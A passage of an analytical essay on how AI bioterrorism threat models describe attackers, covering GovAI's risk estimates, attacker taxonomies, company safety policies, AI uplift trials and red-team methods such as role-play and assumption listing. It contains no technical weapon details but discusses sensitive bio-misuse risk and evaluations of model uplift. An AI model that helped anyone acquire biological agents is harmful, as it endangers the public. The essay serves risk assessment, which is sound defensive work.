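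Past cases can still serve as a baseline. At most six of Carus's 36 cases without known expertise led to anyone acquiring an agent. If AI makes untrained people much more capable, that proportion should rise. If it only attracts more of them, the number of cases should rise while the proportion stays low. But Carus found only 36 such cases in a century. If new ones appear slowly, AI models will have changed several times before investigators have enough cases to notice a difference.

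## Whether current AI threat models share the same omissions

START stopped collecting cases before the most capable AI models appeared, so anyone who wants to know how AI changes the danger has to rely on threat models. Terrorism scholars would expect these models to neglect motive, and sociologists of science would expect them to neglect know-how and organisation. Finding such a gap in one document proves little, because every model leaves something out. An omission is a shared blind spot only if it meets three conditions:

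- The same assumption appears in several models whose writers reached it independently.
- The purpose of the models does not explain it. A study of lone attackers, for example, has good reason to say little about armies.
- It conflicts with what is known about real attackers.

### How the documents describe an attacker

The most detailed public model is in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the AI governance non-profit GovAI. It estimates how much a given test result should change the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, sorted possible attackers into categories for a study of AI and biological misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), which began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes six attributes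 that evaluators should fill in before running a test, so that readers know what kind of attacker they had in mind.

| | Righetti | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor type | One to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation | Individuals and groups of differing ability | Anyone from a single person to a large institution |
| Training | Biologists with laboratory doctorates, other science graduates, everyone else | Graded by ability in biology and in AI | Five levels of subject knowledge and five of skill with AI |
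| Aim | To cause an epidemic; estimated as a yearly rate | Not one of the scales | Not one of the attributes |
| Weapon choice | A virus; the reasons for and against come under motive | Biological, because of the study's subject | Set by the type of harm under test |
| Persistence | Share of attackers still working after a given number of months | Not one of the scales | Length of the project, from under a day to over six months |
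| Group life | Mostly excluded by the limit of five people | Separates individuals from groups | Size, leadership, division of roles and command |

Some other documents focus more on testing AI than on describing attackers. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists the "threat source" as one of three things to analyse, along with the setting in which people use a model and what the model can do. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the 18 models it tested had crossed its early-warning line for biological and chemical risk, and wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling to say more. In the RAND paper *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (2026), Paskov, Lee and colleagues warn that the meaning of a test depends on design choices that evaluators often leave implicit. Both groups recognise gaps in their own field,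 though they may not have filled them.

Motive is the most common omission. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) ranks AI systems by what they can do, how easily people can get them and how bad the consequences could be, but not by what the user wants. Zhang also collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI developers, as they stood in April 2026. Where the policies deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, eight describe the attacker's skill, training or resources. A ninth, xAI's, refers only to "terrorists", and the other three describe no attacker. On motive, these passages contain little more than words such as "malicious" and "determined".

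The companies wrote separate policies, so this is fairly good evidence that an omission has spread. But it has an innocent explanation, because a policy that sets limits on a model's abilities will naturally describe abilities. Zhang left motive out for a similar reason. He wanted to classify the capacities that would help someone do harm with AI, using profiles that did not depend on anyone's identity or affiliation.

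Yet he found it hard to describe a person without mentioning a motive. His example of a biological attacker is a "radicalized graduate researcher" who is ideologically committed and has pursued the goal for months. The profile covers the researcher's knowledge, money and laboratory access, but the radicalism appears only in the accompanying description. An evaluator could complete the profile correctly without asking what this person believes or why biology would serve that belief.

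### GovAI's model step by step

Righetti does include motive, and his figures show how much depends on it. He studies lone attackers who want to cause an epidemic, which he defines as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. He chose them partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. He multiplies six factors:

1. the number of people with a given education and enough money;
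2. the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory;
3. the share of those who would also succeed in the real world, where, for example, the police might find them;
4. the share who would try in a given year;
5. the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths if it does.

He then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In a three-month laboratory trial, it enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus, and it helps graduates produce plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. He assumes that such a system would help other people too, and that some would become more willing to try once they heard that the work was easier. The table gives his central estimates, with an arrow wherever the AI system changes one. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

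| | Biologists with doctorates | Other science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

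Together the three groups would carry out about 0.008 attacks a year without the AI system and 0.057 with it. Righetti thinks about one attack in five would become an epidemic, so the system would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from roughly 0.16 to 1.1 per cent. His own simulations, which draw each factor from a range, give 0.15 and 1.05 per cent. He puts expected deaths at about 2,000 a year without the system and 14,000 with it.

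Those death figures are the medians of his simulations. The average is higher because a few simulated epidemics are enormous. If the results follow a lognormal curve, as many of his inputs do, the average without AI would be about 9,000 deaths a year. A company weighing the cost of a safeguard would also want the average.

### How much depends on motive

Biologists with doctorates make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks before AI arrives, partly because they are more skilled and partly because Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely as other science graduates to try. He argues that they are more aware of the option and more likely to think they would succeed, and he cites Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case. Most experts in his survey also thought biologists were more likely to try. Trained biologists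 have carried out few attacks, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption, but very few would be expected even if it were right.

If biologists were no more likely to attempt an attack than other science graduates, with or without the AI system, the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI would be about 0.05 per cent instead of 0.16. With AI it would be about 0.9 per cent, so the system would multiply the risk by about 17 instead of seven. An evaluator could thus more than double the apparent effect of AI just by changing an assumption about who wants to attack.

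In Righetti's estimates, the size of the population matters much less than motive. He puts the number of science graduates with enough money at 10 to 40 million, and moving from the low end to the high end raises the chance of an epidemic with AI from 0.8 to 1.8 per cent. The top of his range for how many of them would try is a hundred times the bottom. If AI doubles both ends of that range, as it doubles his central estimate, the chance of an epidemic runs from 0.5 to 7.3 per cent. Yet he rates the evidence as high for the number of people and low for motive.

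He estimated motive in several ways. Past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons suggested about 0.01 would-be attackers a year per million science graduates. A comparison with plots to assassinate American presidents suggested about 0.1. Some survey answers were so high that he thought respondents had misread the question. He sensibly gave the historical comparisons more weight than the survey, but still had to choose a figure by judgment.

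Righetti also tested what happens when skill and motive change together. If only the skill of science graduates rises, so that 10 per cent of them could make a virus, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their motivation rises, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year, so studying either change alone would badly underestimate their combined effect. His central AI estimate already includes some of this effect, because he assumes that an easier task doubles the interest of everyone except the biologists. Without that assumption, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent.

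In calculating these figures, Righetti also assumes that, within each group, the rate of motivation is the same among people who could make a virus and people who could not. If violent people tend to be the less able members of their group, the true risk is lower than he calculates. START's records suggest that they are, but cover education too poorly to be conclusive.

### Persistence and the dieters

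Righetti does account for persistence. He estimates that, of people who put in at least one month, 32 per cent would still be working after three months, 16 per cent after six and 8 per cent after a year. He drew on bomb plots, cases of biological terrorism and crime, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey. Survey respondents expected attackers to give up somewhat sooner than the case studies suggest.

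Using the survey's answers, he calculates that the few science graduates who would work for at least a year account for 63 per cent of the group's expected successes. An AI system that mainly helped these people would not greatly increase the total. To do that, it would have to help the others succeed within three to six months, before most of them gave up. The Active Site trial was too short to show how many novices would have continued for a year, and its participants did not have to fear the police.

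Righetti relies mainly on other evidence, but he also checked his estimates against how long ordinary people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. This comparison looks like plain mirror-imaging, since someone planning mass murder may be far more committed than a dieter, or far more frightened. Righetti calls it a sanity check and admits that it may not carry over to terrorists. The assumption that biologists, other graduates and everyone else would persist equally long is more open to question, though he acknowledges that biologists might make more attempts because they expect to succeed.

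### Volunteers in place of attackers

Early tests of AI and biological weapons had to use volunteers in place of attackers. In RAND's red-team study, whose final results were published in 2024, teams of three researchers played the attackers and planned an operation, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. RAND found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. OpenAI's trial, published in January 2024, used 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and any advantage from GPT-4 was too small to distinguish from chance.

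Both studies are now outdated as evidence about AI because models have improved so much, but they still show what evaluators could and could not learn from volunteers. OpenAI's study included experts as well as students, so even in 2024 not every test used a novice as its attacker. In both studies, however, the organisers supplied the motive and chose the weapon, so participants did not have to decide whether biology was worth the effort and could not switch to a bomb.

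Much of this has a practical explanation, because universities can recruit students with no laboratory training but cannot recruit terrorists. The same limit applies to newer work. Zhang describes a trial that Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities ran in March 2026, in which novices using several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices using ordinary internet search. A result that large deserves careful attention, but it was measured only in people who agreed to answer questions.

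The companies can write about what terrorists want without recruiting any, using court records, databases of plots and decades of scholarship, so recruitment cannot explain why their policies contain so little about motive. Righetti and Zhang both used some of these sources.

### How independent the documents are

Agreement among several threat models is weaker evidence if their writers read the same sources. Righetti and Zhang both cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on barriers to bioweapons, and the Virology Capabilities Test. Zhang derived his six attributes mainly from four earlier works, including two from RAND, one of which is the paper by Paskov and colleagues. A mistake that appeared in all these documents might be a single mistake copied several times.

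Vogel complained in 2013 that technical assessments overlooked tacit knowledge, but some AI threat modellers now consider it. Zhang builds his scale of subject knowledge partly on a theory of tacit knowledge and partly on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's distinction between novices, people with advanced theoretical training and people with practical weapons experience. Righetti sets out the arguments on both sides of the tacit knowledge debate before estimating laboratory success. The sociologists may still think these writers underrate the problem.

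Righetti also asked people from rival camps to check his work. He thanks Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Roger Brent, who disagree sharply about how much protection tacit knowledge gives, for discussions and interviews. His six expert reviewers included Vogel and the terrorism scholar Gary Ackerman, along with specialists in biotechnology, statistics and AI. Five superforecasters also reviewed the model. The experts' median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.2 per cent without the AI system to 0.6 per cent with it. They thought 350,000 people could carry out such an attack with the system, about a third of Righetti's figure.

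The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, which probably influenced their answers, so their rough agreement with him is weak support. Their disagreements are more informative because they persisted despite that influence. For some factors, some reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap. People who shared one picture of the attacker would be unlikely to differ that much, although the reviewers could still all have overlooked the same question.

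### Secrecy and caution as explanations

Fuller threat models may exist in secret. Righetti says government agencies may have private information that would narrow the estimate of motive, and he withheld some sensitive details from his own report. Public records may also miss many attempts. They show about one incident involving a particular toxin every three years in the United States, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year probably intend to use it. If public records missed epidemic attackers to the same extent, his estimate for a world without AI would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 4.5 per cent a year.

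People who want that toxin may have nothing in common with people who want an epidemic, but the example shows that secrecy could explain why public models cover motive so thinly. Outsiders cannot check this explanation, and secret models are not necessarily better. American analysts had secret intelligence about Iraq and still misread Saddam Hussein. In any case, an AI company without access to classified work must base its decisions on unclassified work.

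Deliberate caution explains the companies' policies better than it explains the research. A company that assumes the attacker is willing, and asks only whether its model would help, has chosen to risk overestimating the threat rather than underestimating it. Righetti tried to give his best estimate of each factor, with a range around it, and compared the result with other public health priorities. Because he was not describing a worst case, he cannot defend his treatment of motive as a precaution if it is wrong.

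Evaluators also can't decide which attacker to study just by being cautious. Righetti picked lone attackers because AI could change their chances the most, which is a reasonable scope for a single report. But if every evaluator chose this way, the field would focus on the people AI helps most and learn least about those most likely to attack. Righetti warns that his estimate may be a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI because it leaves out states and larger groups.

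### What the documents do not share

The documents do not all assume that the attacker is a novice. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a Meta model, distinguishes the risk of low- and moderately skilled people obtaining medium-impact weapons from the risk of highly skilled people obtaining high-impact ones. In Righetti's model, experts pose most of the risk until AI improves. Zhang's hypothetical attacker is a graduate researcher, and he suggests testing that scenario with participants who have real expertise, because a test on second-year undergraduates would measure the wrong thing. Several company policies also set separate thresholds for experts.

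The documents do all treat the attacker as having already chosen, or nearly chosen, a biological weapon. This conflicts with START's record of plotters who switched to ordinary weapons, but the documents' purpose is enough to explain the omission. An attacker who switches to a bomb is no longer part of the risk Righetti is estimating, and he discusses why most terrorists would prefer a bomb in the first place. The omission would matter if a government used his figures to judge how many lives a safeguard saves overall.

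Group life is more likely to be a real blind spot. Zhang ranks organisations from one person or a small cluster up to institutions of a hundred people or more, with each level adding something useful, such as leadership, specialised roles, central command or institutional memory. His evidence includes research that links the size and connections of terrorist organisations to how many people they kill, but that research covers terrorism in general.

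Organisational problems have often hindered biological weapons work, as they did in the Iraqi and Soviet programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied. Zhang places Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-agent programme, which cost about $69 million in today's money, in his highest financial tier, yet the same cult's biological work failed. His ladder does not account for rivalry, distrust or a leader who promotes his friends, so a dysfunctional group could receive the same profile as one that worked well together.

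This assumption conflicts with the record, and Zhang's purpose doesn't excuse it, since he set out to describe the capacity of organisations. It is much harder to show that other writers share it. Zhang took the idea of grading attackers by organisation partly from RAND, so those two sources are not independent. Righetti mostly avoids the subject by limiting his attackers to five people. The experts behind the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's categories seem to have held a different view. By Righetti's account, they gave a highly skilled individual a 55 to 75 per cent chance of success and a "somewhat capable" group only 40 to 50 per cent. They may have been thinking of the problems that come with working in groups, or may have pictured less talented members.

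In an organisation, the person who uses an AI model may also not be the person who wants the weapon, as may have been the case in some of Anthropic's five cases. Righetti excludes states, so his model does not have to deal with this. Zhang intends his attributes to cover every kind of attacker, but an evaluator applying them to one of those cases would have to choose between profiling the scientist and profiling the institution. The scientist's profile would include expert knowledge and perhaps a modest budget, while the institution's would include large facilities and a long time horizon. Neither would show whether the scientist knew what the work was for.

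## Whether red-hat analysis and other remedies work

Evaluators who realise that their threat model leaves out motive or group life need a way to fill the gap. Intelligence manuals recommend red-hat analysis. Researchers seem not to have tested the full procedure, but they have tested its premise that people predict others better when they imagine themselves in the others' place. In most of the tests, doing this made no difference to accuracy.

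### The procedure in the manuals

The US Army's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2015) calls the method "red team analysis" and gives much the same steps as the textbook *Security Analysis Text*. The Army suggests that the team include people who know the adversary's language and culture, as well as some who share the adversary's ethnic background or have worked in similar conditions. The team works apart from the ordinary analysts. It asks first-person questions, such as what "my peers, family, or tribe" would expect, and drafts memos or policy papers in which the adversary makes specific decisions.

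Unlike ordinary intelligence reports, these papers contain no caveats, are rarely cleared with other experts, and are not presented as a consensus. The Army's handbook justifies them as a way to provoke thought. But it also calls for each paper to give a prediction, although it describes red teaming in general as not predictive. A paper that turns out to be wrong can still start a useful argument, but as a method of prediction, these papers have to be right more often than analysts are without them. A reader who receives an unhedged memo in a foreign leader's voice may not know whether it is meant to provoke thought or to predict what the leader will do.

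The Army acknowledges that red-hat analysis takes a lot of time and that a team cannot think like the adversary without a sophisticated understanding of it. The people best equipped to do the analysis are also those who were least likely to mirror-image in the first place. The Army also acknowledges that analysts "can never truly escape their own experiences and mindsets", so the most the method can do is stop them from mirror-imaging without noticing.

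### Thinking as the other side and acting as the other side

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 second-year students to think about how the parties to nine real conflicts would see their situation, and then to predict what the parties decided. The naval postgraduates were right in 31 per cent of their 101 forecasts and the other students in 33 per cent of 107. Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. With about a hundred forecasts per group, luck alone could easily produce gaps this small, so neither group did clearly better than guessing.

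Green and Armstrong compared these results with those from groups of novices who role-played the people involved and interacted with one another. The groups' decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) had already found a similar gap. Green disguised eight real conflicts, gave people a list of possible decisions, and excluded anyone who recognised the case. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

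| Conflict | Guessing | Students using their own judgment | Game theorists | Students acting the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' union and the government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Sports team owners and players | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker trying to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Rival managers in one corporation | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
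| An employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay and conditions | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did best in every conflict. In the artists' dispute, the game theorists and the students who relied on judgment did much worse than guessing, which suggests that most of them shared a wrong idea of what the parties would do. Experience did not help the game theorists. Those with less than five years of it were right 38 per cent of the time, and the rest 29 per cent. Yet when Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and other people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected the forecasts to be, the median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-players.

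Role-playing probably helps because nobody has to work out everyone's reactions alone. Someone who thinks through a pay dispute alone must imagine the union's demand, the employer's answer and the union's reply, and a mistake at any stage makes the later predictions wrong. In a role-play, each person responds to an offer that another player has made.

Red-hat analysis falls between the two methods. The naval postgraduates had no special knowledge of the parties, so their failure does not show that a well-informed team would fail. But in red-hat analysis nobody plays the other side and answers back, and that interaction seems to have made the role-plays accurate. The results fit Heuer's view that analysts break their habits only by acting a part in a group, and they give little support to writing memos in the first person.

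These tests come from people who already favoured role-playing, the method that did best. Armstrong had recommended it in a forecasting handbook ten years earlier. The role-players were also wrong more than a third of the time, although Green got the right answer in seven of the eight conflicts by combining the results of several role-plays.

### Why imagining a viewpoint adds so little

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested simpler judgments in 25 experiments, which asked some participants to adopt another person's perspective and then measured how accurately they judged that person. The tasks included recognising emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies, and predicting a spouse's preferences. Perspective-taking did not consistently improve accuracy. If anything, it made people slightly less accurate, and it sometimes made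 them more confident. Of 336 people who read a description of one such task, 68 per cent expected perspective-taking to improve accuracy.

The instruction made people rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no better. An example with invented numbers shows how a person can become less self-centred without becoming more accurate. Suppose an analyst must answer 100 yes-or-no questions about what another person thinks, and the two agree on 80. An analyst who projects, giving their own answer to each question, will get 80 right. An analyst who distrusts projection but knows nothing more can only guess, and will get about 50 right. If the two agree on only 30 questions, projection gets 30 right and guessing still gets about 50, so giving up projection helps even though the analyst has learned nothing about the other person.

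Earlier studies often chose topics on which people were known to disagree, such as what buyers and sellers want, so any method that reduced projection would appear to work. Projection works when people are alike. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had projected their own completely.

Imagining an opponent's perspective can also produce a caricature. Epley and other colleagues found that people in competitive negotiations who adopted the opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. A threat analyst trying to avoid mirror-imaging could similarly overestimate an enemy's malice.

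In the last of the 25 experiments, talking with the other person improved accuracy, but imagining that person's perspective still did not. Eyal and colleagues conclude that understanding somebody usually requires new information about them.

### From negotiators and spouses to people in hiding

These findings apply only partly to a secretive attacker. Someone who wants to kill thousands of people differs from an evaluator more than spouses differ from each other, so avoiding projection should help more often than it did in these experiments. As in the arithmetic, though, avoiding it only removes a known error. Conversation worked in the experiments, but evaluators cannot talk to an attacker who is unknown and in hiding.

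Green's conflicts resemble a secret attack even less. The parties had identified each other and stated their positions, they were about to decide, and the forecasters chose from a short list of outcomes. An attacker working in secret has no negotiating partner, and choosing a weapon or continuing after months of failure is not mainly a response to an offer. A 60 per cent success rate in labour and business disputes therefore does not show how well role-players would predict such a person.

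Role-playing might transfer better to decisions that people argue out within a group. One of Green's cases was a contest between managers of the same corporation, and the role-players were right 59 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for the game theorists. This is only one case, though, and members of a violent group may fear that a colleague will kill them or report them to the police, which corporate managers usually do not.

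Even a good profile of a group may become outdated. According to the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, non-state adversaries can adapt faster than the people who monitor them.

None of these tests deal with an adversary's skill either. A biologist who role-plays a beginner still has her training, and she may not notice that she is using it. In studies of the curse of expertise, asking people to consider a beginner's point of view did not remove the bias. Red-hat analysis can at best correct evaluators' tendency to project their own goals and reasoning onto an adversary, and they need another way to judge the adversary's ability.

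### What red-team specialists know about their own methods

The University at Albany's centre for red teaming reviewed the practices that manuals and articles recommend and graded the evidence for each. It lists ten sources that advise red teams to avoid mirror-imaging. It found that the whole field seems to accept this advice, but that nobody in the red-teaming literature had tested it directly. The experiments by Green, Armstrong and Eyal's team come from forecasting and psychology research instead.

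Few people dispute the advice to avoid mirror-imaging, but whether a particular procedure reduces it needs testing. A test would have to compare predictions from teams that did and didn't follow the procedure with what an adversary actually did. This is difficult because adversaries rarely publish their reasons.

The Albany centre also found only anecdotal support for mixing knowledge, experience and cultural backgrounds on a team, which eight sources recommend. Johnston's account of his Defense Department team gives a reason for doubt, because the team included a man from the adversary's region but paid him little attention. Long lists of sources can also reflect less experience than they appear to. Most of the sources that urge leaders to support their red teams cite the same 2003 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

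Specialists in biological threats have adopted the same untested belief. Zhang and Gronvall (2020), in *Red Teaming the Biological Sciences for Deliberate Threats*, recommend red teaming partly because they think it avoids some flaws of other threat assessments, including mirror-imaging. Their article, one of the ten sources on Albany's list, also contains a history of biological exercises, which they divide into simulations and vulnerability probes. A probe can reveal a gap in a defence, but not whether a real adversary would have looked there.

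Zhang and Gronvall also discuss the difficulty of modelling biological agents realistically at a reasonable cost. If the organisers of an exercise save money by assuming that the difficult work succeeds, they project skill onto the adversary through the rules, however carefully the players imagine its motives. Zhang and Gronvall propose adding more analytical tools to the British defence ministry's framework for red teams, which might make exercises more consistent and so at least allow them to be compared.

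Evidence about the wider family of structured techniques is a little better. A National Research Council volume includes red-hat analysis in this family and notes that researchers still debate whether such techniques improve analysis. Artner and colleagues list several experiments:

- In 2000 structured testing of hypotheses clearly improved military analysts' accuracy in one trial and did little in another.
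- In 2004 a technique for weighing evidence against several competing explanations reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among people without an intelligence background.
- In two experiments that Philip Tetlock reported in 2005, developing scenarios made predictions less accurate.

Artner and colleagues also read 63 American intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014 and found signs of a structured technique in 18. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, partly because many used alternative scenarios, which are designed to do that. The reviewers did not check whether the papers' judgments were accurate. One paper described scenarios from a foreign government's point of view without making clear whether spies had learned what that government was considering or the analysts had imagined it. A red-hat memo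 without caveats could cause the same confusion.

Analysts may not use a technique even if it works. In a survey of 80 analysts at one American intelligence agency, included in the doctoral dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a third reported never using structured techniques. Training and belief in the techniques' value were both associated with using them. Time pressure made no significant difference, although many of the analysts interviewed by Artner and colleagues complained about it.

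### People chosen to resemble the adversary

Analysts who cannot think like the adversary could ask someone who does. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) advises choosing role-players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. Green's students were nothing like Syrian or Iraqi officials and still predicted the water dispute correctly 90 per cent of the time, but game theorists also did well on that case, so it may have been easy. None of these studies compared players who resembled the parties with players who did not.

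Studies with proxy participants apply the same idea on a larger scale. For *Experimental Red Teaming to Support Integration of Information in Joint Operations*, Ackerman, Clifford and colleagues (2021) recruited 223 people in the United States whose cultural backgrounds resembled those of populations in Taiwan and south-eastern Europe. They ran six experiments to test propositions about propaganda from earlier expert studies and exercises. The experiments did not support the proposition that messages consistent with an audience's existing beliefs would be more believable. Proxies can therefore at least cast doubt on an expert's plausible guess before anyone acts on it. Only a matching survey in Taiwan could show whether the participants answered as people there would have.

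A wargame designer describes a rougher attempt in START's *Modelling audience populations*. In 2015 American soldiers wanted to test messages for people in Iraq's Anbar province, then under the Islamic State, but could not reach anyone there. The designer's group recruited stand-ins, preferring expatriate Sunnis from Anbar, then other Iraqi Sunnis, then other Sunni Arabs and Arabic-speaking experts who had worked in Iraq. The results were helpful, but the designer admits that "we winged it" and thinks the science of choosing stand-ins is far less developed than it should be.

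In both projects the proxies represented ordinary audiences, so it made sense to match them by culture. Culture matters less for a mass murderer, because almost everyone who shares the murderer's language, religion or home town would refuse to take part. The proxies would lack the attacker's distinguishing trait, a willingness to commit mass murder. Choosing them by background could even mislead evaluators into treating a whole community as a guide to its most violent member.

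### Mixed panels, case files and interviews

Vogel wants social scientists and other outsiders to join the technical experts. This is reasonable because different professions seem to make different mistakes, but adding experts does not guarantee a better forecast. In Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, 106 expert forecasts of eight real conflicts were little better than 169 by novices, and neither set was much better than guessing. Averaging forecasts does not always help either. Virologists and superforecasters predicted how novices without AI would perform in the Active Site trial. The average of the two groups' median forecasts would have been closer to the result than the virologists' median but further from it than the superforecasters'.

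How a panel works may matter as much as who is on it. The dissertation on foreign affairs concludes from a review of past research that conflict tends to improve analysis, while face-to-face collaboration makes groups less creative. A panel could use both findings by having members write their answers alone and argue afterwards.

Researchers disagree about whether to appoint someone to argue the opposite case, a practice known as devil's advocacy. The dissertation finds moderate to strong support for the practice. But Artner and colleagues cite studies in which it did not make people genuinely reconsider their view and sometimes made them more confident in it. Perhaps people discount an objection when they know the objector doesn't believe it. A terrorism scholar who sincerely thinks the biologists are wrong might be harder to ignore.

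Case files and court records provide new information, which perspective-taking does not. They show what people with violent aims chose, whom they recruited and when they gave up. START's researchers learned from them that some plotters had switched to bombs. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) proposes a formal procedure for using such cases because forecasters usually draw on analogies in an unstructured way. In threat assessment, for example, an evaluator may pick Aum Shinrikyo because it comes to mind first. An evaluator who has to list several cases, and how each differs from the present one, will find it harder to base a whole argument on a single case.

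The records are still a biased sample of attackers, and they can't include attacks that nobody has tried. Global Security Review's *Is Bioterrorism Really on the Horizon* accepts that terrorists generally lack biological skills but defends red-team exercises because "there is a first time for everything". Its example is an exercise held after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, in which participants suggested that hijacked planes could be used as missiles. This shows that participants can imagine attacks that aren't in the records. It would be better evidence for red teaming if we knew how many other scenarios they raised and how many of those never happened.

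Interviews with former extremists are the closest substitute for the conversation that worked in the experiment by Eyal and colleagues. A researcher can ask why someone rejected one weapon, what the group quarrelled about, or what made a member leave, details that are seldom found in court records. The 27 former Boko Haram members who described their use of AI show that such interviews are possible.

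But people's accounts of their past are not always accurate. A prisoner may shape his account in the hope of release, and a former member may want to seem less committed than he was. Those who left may also have differed from those who stayed. Even an honest witness may not know why the leaders acted, as Zilinskas found with managers in the Soviet programme. And because very few extremists have worked on biological weapons, most could explain why a group ignored such weapons but not why another group might choose them. Interviewers can make these accounts more useful by comparing them with documents from the time.

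### Scored forecasts and written assumptions

Researchers can score forecasts of laboratory trials against a biological result, an advantage no other remedy here has. The Active Site trial showed which forecasters had judged beginners more realistically. Scoring also shows forecasters how other people performed, and this kind of feedback reduced errors in Loewenstein's puzzle experiments.

A good score applies only to the question the forecaster answered. Someone who correctly predicts what volunteers can do in eight weeks has not shown that they understand terrorists, and may be wrong about the next AI model. Researchers could also ask for forecasts about motive, such as how many new plots the courts will reveal in a year and what kinds of people will be behind them. With so few plots a year, it would take a long time to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. The scores would also cover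 only the plots that police discover, which may not resemble the rest.

Writing down what an assessment assumes about the attacker is much less work; the US Army's version takes an hour or two. Analysts write out their current view and every premise it depends on, stated or unstated. They ask why each premise must be true, keep the ones the conclusion needs, and note what evidence would make them give each one up. The IrregularChat Wiki summarises a textbook version in which the group also labels each assumption as supported, uncertain or unsupported.

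One of the CIA papers that Artner and colleagues read, for example, identified four assumptions behind a widely held judgment, set out the evidence for and against each, and considered what would follow if the judgment was wrong. It also examined whether the judgment had once been true but no longer was, and recorded dissenting views.

An AI company could do the same with a sentence such as "the attacker has already chosen a biological weapon". This is acceptable as a statement of what a test covers, but unsupported as a claim about violent people in general, because most choose something else and some plotters switch. Readers can tell which the company means only if it writes this down. They can then object if somebody uses the test to estimate how many attacks will happen.

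*Red Team Methodology*, from Sandia National Laboratories, gives a related reason for keeping a written description of the adversary. A red team may be able to play two adversaries but not a third, and even a team with the right skills may not use the adversary's full range of behaviour. The organisers would never notice unless they had a description to compare with the team's conduct. Johnston's colleagues might have had to take the man from the region more seriously if they had first written down how much planning and communication the adversary could manage.

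No experiment shows that listing assumptions makes threat assessments more accurate. Listing them can become what Artner and colleagues call a box-checking exercise. People also cannot list assumptions they do not know they are making, which is a good reason to have someone from another profession review the list. For example, a sociologist may ask who taught the attacker, and a terrorism scholar may ask why the attacker did not use a gun instead of a pathogen.

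### The risk of spreading harmful ideas

Some of these remedies could help the people they are meant to stop. A red-hat paper is a plausible account of an adversary's decisions with the doubts removed, and a leaked copy might be more useful to an adversary than to an analyst. Records of role-plays and vulnerability probes carry a similar risk. If al-Zawahiri's memo is accurate, even a vague public warning can do harm.

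The risk is smaller when evaluators ask about people instead of methods. They can list assumptions about an attacker's aims, patience and colleagues, or interview somebody about why they abandoned a plot, without technical details. Court files may contain details that a researcher should leave out, but the motive, organisation and outcome are usually enough to compare cases.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from correcting assumptions, as intelligence analysts found during the influenza dispute. A company could publish its assumptions about who the attacker is and what that person wants, and show the technical parts only to reviewers it trusts. If it chose only biologists, they would probably share its mistakes about what beginners can do.
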